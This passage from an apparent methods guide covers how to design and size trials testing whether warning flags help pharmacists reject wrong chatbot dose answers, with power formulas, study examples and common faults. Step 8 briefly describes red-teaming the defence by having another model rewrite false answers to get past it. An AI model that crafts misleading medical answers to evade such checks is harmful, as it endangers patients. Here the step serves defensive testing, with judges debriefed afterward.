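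7. Retest later with new items. Some judges should take their first test only at this point, because an early test can itself make training last longer. For flags, a large trial can give some judges the flags throughout, give others none, and have the rest start or stop using them at different times. This "stepped double wedge" design shows whether the benefit wears off and whether people judge worse once the flags are gone. With few judges, it is more efficient to compare only those who always have flags with those who never do.

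8. Add an adaptive persuader if somebody might deliberately try to mislead the judges. A simple version is to describe the defence to another model and have it rewrite the false answers to get past it. Afterwards, tell the judges which answers were false, so that nobody leaves with a dangerous belief about doses.

9. Fix the decision rule before the first judge starts. This includes the main measures, the reasons for excluding anyone, and the largest acceptable loss on correct answers.

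The break-even formula can supply that last figure. Suppose 10% of the chatbot's answers are wrong, and accepting a wrong dose is three times as bad as rejecting a correct one. A 15-point gain on false answers would then exactly offset a 5-point loss on correct ones. The hospital might decide to adopt the flags only if the trial shows a gain on false answers and rules out a loss of 5 points or more on correct ones.

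### How many judges?

Trials usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. With a two-sided significance level of 5%, the number of independent judgements needed in each arm is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected rates in the two arms, and d is the smallest difference that would matter. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power.

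If pharmacists reject 50% of false answers without the defence, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 65%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.15², or about 167 judgements per arm.

For correct answers, the hospital wants to show that any loss is smaller than 5 points. This is a non-inferiority test, and the defence passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss is below 5 points. If pharmacists accept 80% of correct answers and the defence does no harm, both rates are 0.80 and d is 0.05. That gives 7.84 × 0.32 / 0.05², or about 1,004 judgements per arm. This is six times the earlier number, mainly because d is a third of the size and the formula divides by its square.

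Judgements by the same person are not independent, because some people are more trusting than others. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. If it is 0.1 and each person judges ten items of each kind, the required number of judgements rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9:

| Aim | Independent judgements per arm | Judges per arm, with 10 items of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 50% to 65% in the rejection of false items | 167 | 32 |
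| Rule out a 5-point loss on correct items accepted 80% of the time | 1,004 | 191 |

The second figure is for a defence that does no harm. If the defence actually causes a 1-point loss, ruling out a 5-point loss takes about 300 judges per arm.

A pilot can replace some of these assumptions with data. For *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), researchers first tested 57 people, fitted a statistical model to their answers, and used it to simulate experiments with up to 500 participants. In the simulations, 300 participants gave more than 80% power. A trial should also recruit extra people to allow for exclusions. A study by He and colleagues needed 244 participants and recruited 314, of whom 65 failed an attention check.

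### Why a small trial can miss the cost

A hospital that plans only for the first row of the table will recruit 32 pharmacists per arm, which gives it an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point gain. If the defence also causes a 5-point loss on correct answers, the trial has only about a 20% chance of detecting it. The hospital would probably find no significant loss and might conclude that the defence is harmless.

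Even if both arms accepted exactly 80% of correct answers, the trial would establish little, because the confidence interval for the difference would run from a loss of about 8.5 points to a gain of the same size. Similarly, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, a study of 42 doctors, found that an AI's benefit did not differ significantly between intermediate and senior doctors (p = .10), but says this is no evidence that the benefit was equal.

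All the trials with doctors described above had far fewer than 191 judges per arm. Few hospitals have that many pharmacists, so several hospitals might have to run the trial together. Accepting a loss of up to 10 points would reduce the number needed to 48 judges per arm, but a loss that large would outweigh the 15-point gain in the example.

Another option is to show each judge more correct answers than false ones. With 30 correct answers per judge, the trial needs about 131 judges per arm instead of 191. If each judge still sees ten false answers, a quarter of the answers are false instead of half, which is closer to everyday work.

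### Common faults

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Only false items | The results give a rate for resisting errors but none for accepting correct answers. |
| Flags that are always right | The flags come from the answer key, so no judge ever sees a false flag or an error without a flag. |
| Unequal dropout | More people leave one arm than the other, or the people who finish differ in experience between the arms. |
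| Judges who guess the purpose | Even without the defence, judges reject far more correct answers than they do at work, or say afterwards that they were looking for traps. |
| Too few distinct items | The result changes substantially when the researchers leave out one or two items. |

Unequal dropout can make a treatment appear to have an effect when it has none. Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found that dropout in online experiments is common and often differs between conditions. In one of their examples, described in Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, people who had to justify their views on gun control seemed to become more supportive of restrictions. This was because 36% of them had quit, mostly opponents of gun control, while nobody had quit the control group.

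A defence that makes judges write out their reasons could drive away impatient judges in the same way. Researchers should report how many people drop out of each arm and try to collect answers from everyone they assigned. Zhou and Fishbach halved dropout with two simple instructions, one of which told people how important it was not to quit midway.

Hiding the purpose of a trial is harder. Chanda and colleagues did not tell doctors in the invitation that some of the AI's answers and sources were wrong. Judges behave more naturally when they haven't been warned about errors, but only until they notice them, and a hospital can't easily hide the purpose from the same staff again. Asking judges at the end what they thought the trial was about will show how many guessed its purpose.

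The number of distinct items matters because some errors are much easier to catch than others. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations from GPT-4, an old model, were 12.2 points more accurate than those working without AI. They followed 30% of its wrong diagnoses, while radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed 63% to 80%.

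But GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases when it reasoned step by step, and its first choice was wrong on seven when it gave a list. So the groups saw different errors, and a few unusually tempting errors could explain much of the difference. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step explanations had no significant advantage.

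Adding judges does not solve this problem. Suppose a defence does no harm to correct answers on average, but its effect varies between answers with a standard deviation of 10 points. With only ten correct answers in the trial, the average effect would be uncertain by about 6 points either way even with unlimited judges, so the trial could not rule out a 5-point loss. The figure of 191 judges per arm therefore applies only to the answers in the trial.

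In simulations of an online language experiment, *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024) found that 45 participants were enough for 80% power with 90 items. With 20 items, power stayed below 60% even with 96 participants. But judges of AI answers don't all have to see every item, so the hospital could prepare 100 correct answers and show each pharmacist a random ten. It would need about 280 pharmacists per arm to rule out a 5-point loss for answers of that kind in general.
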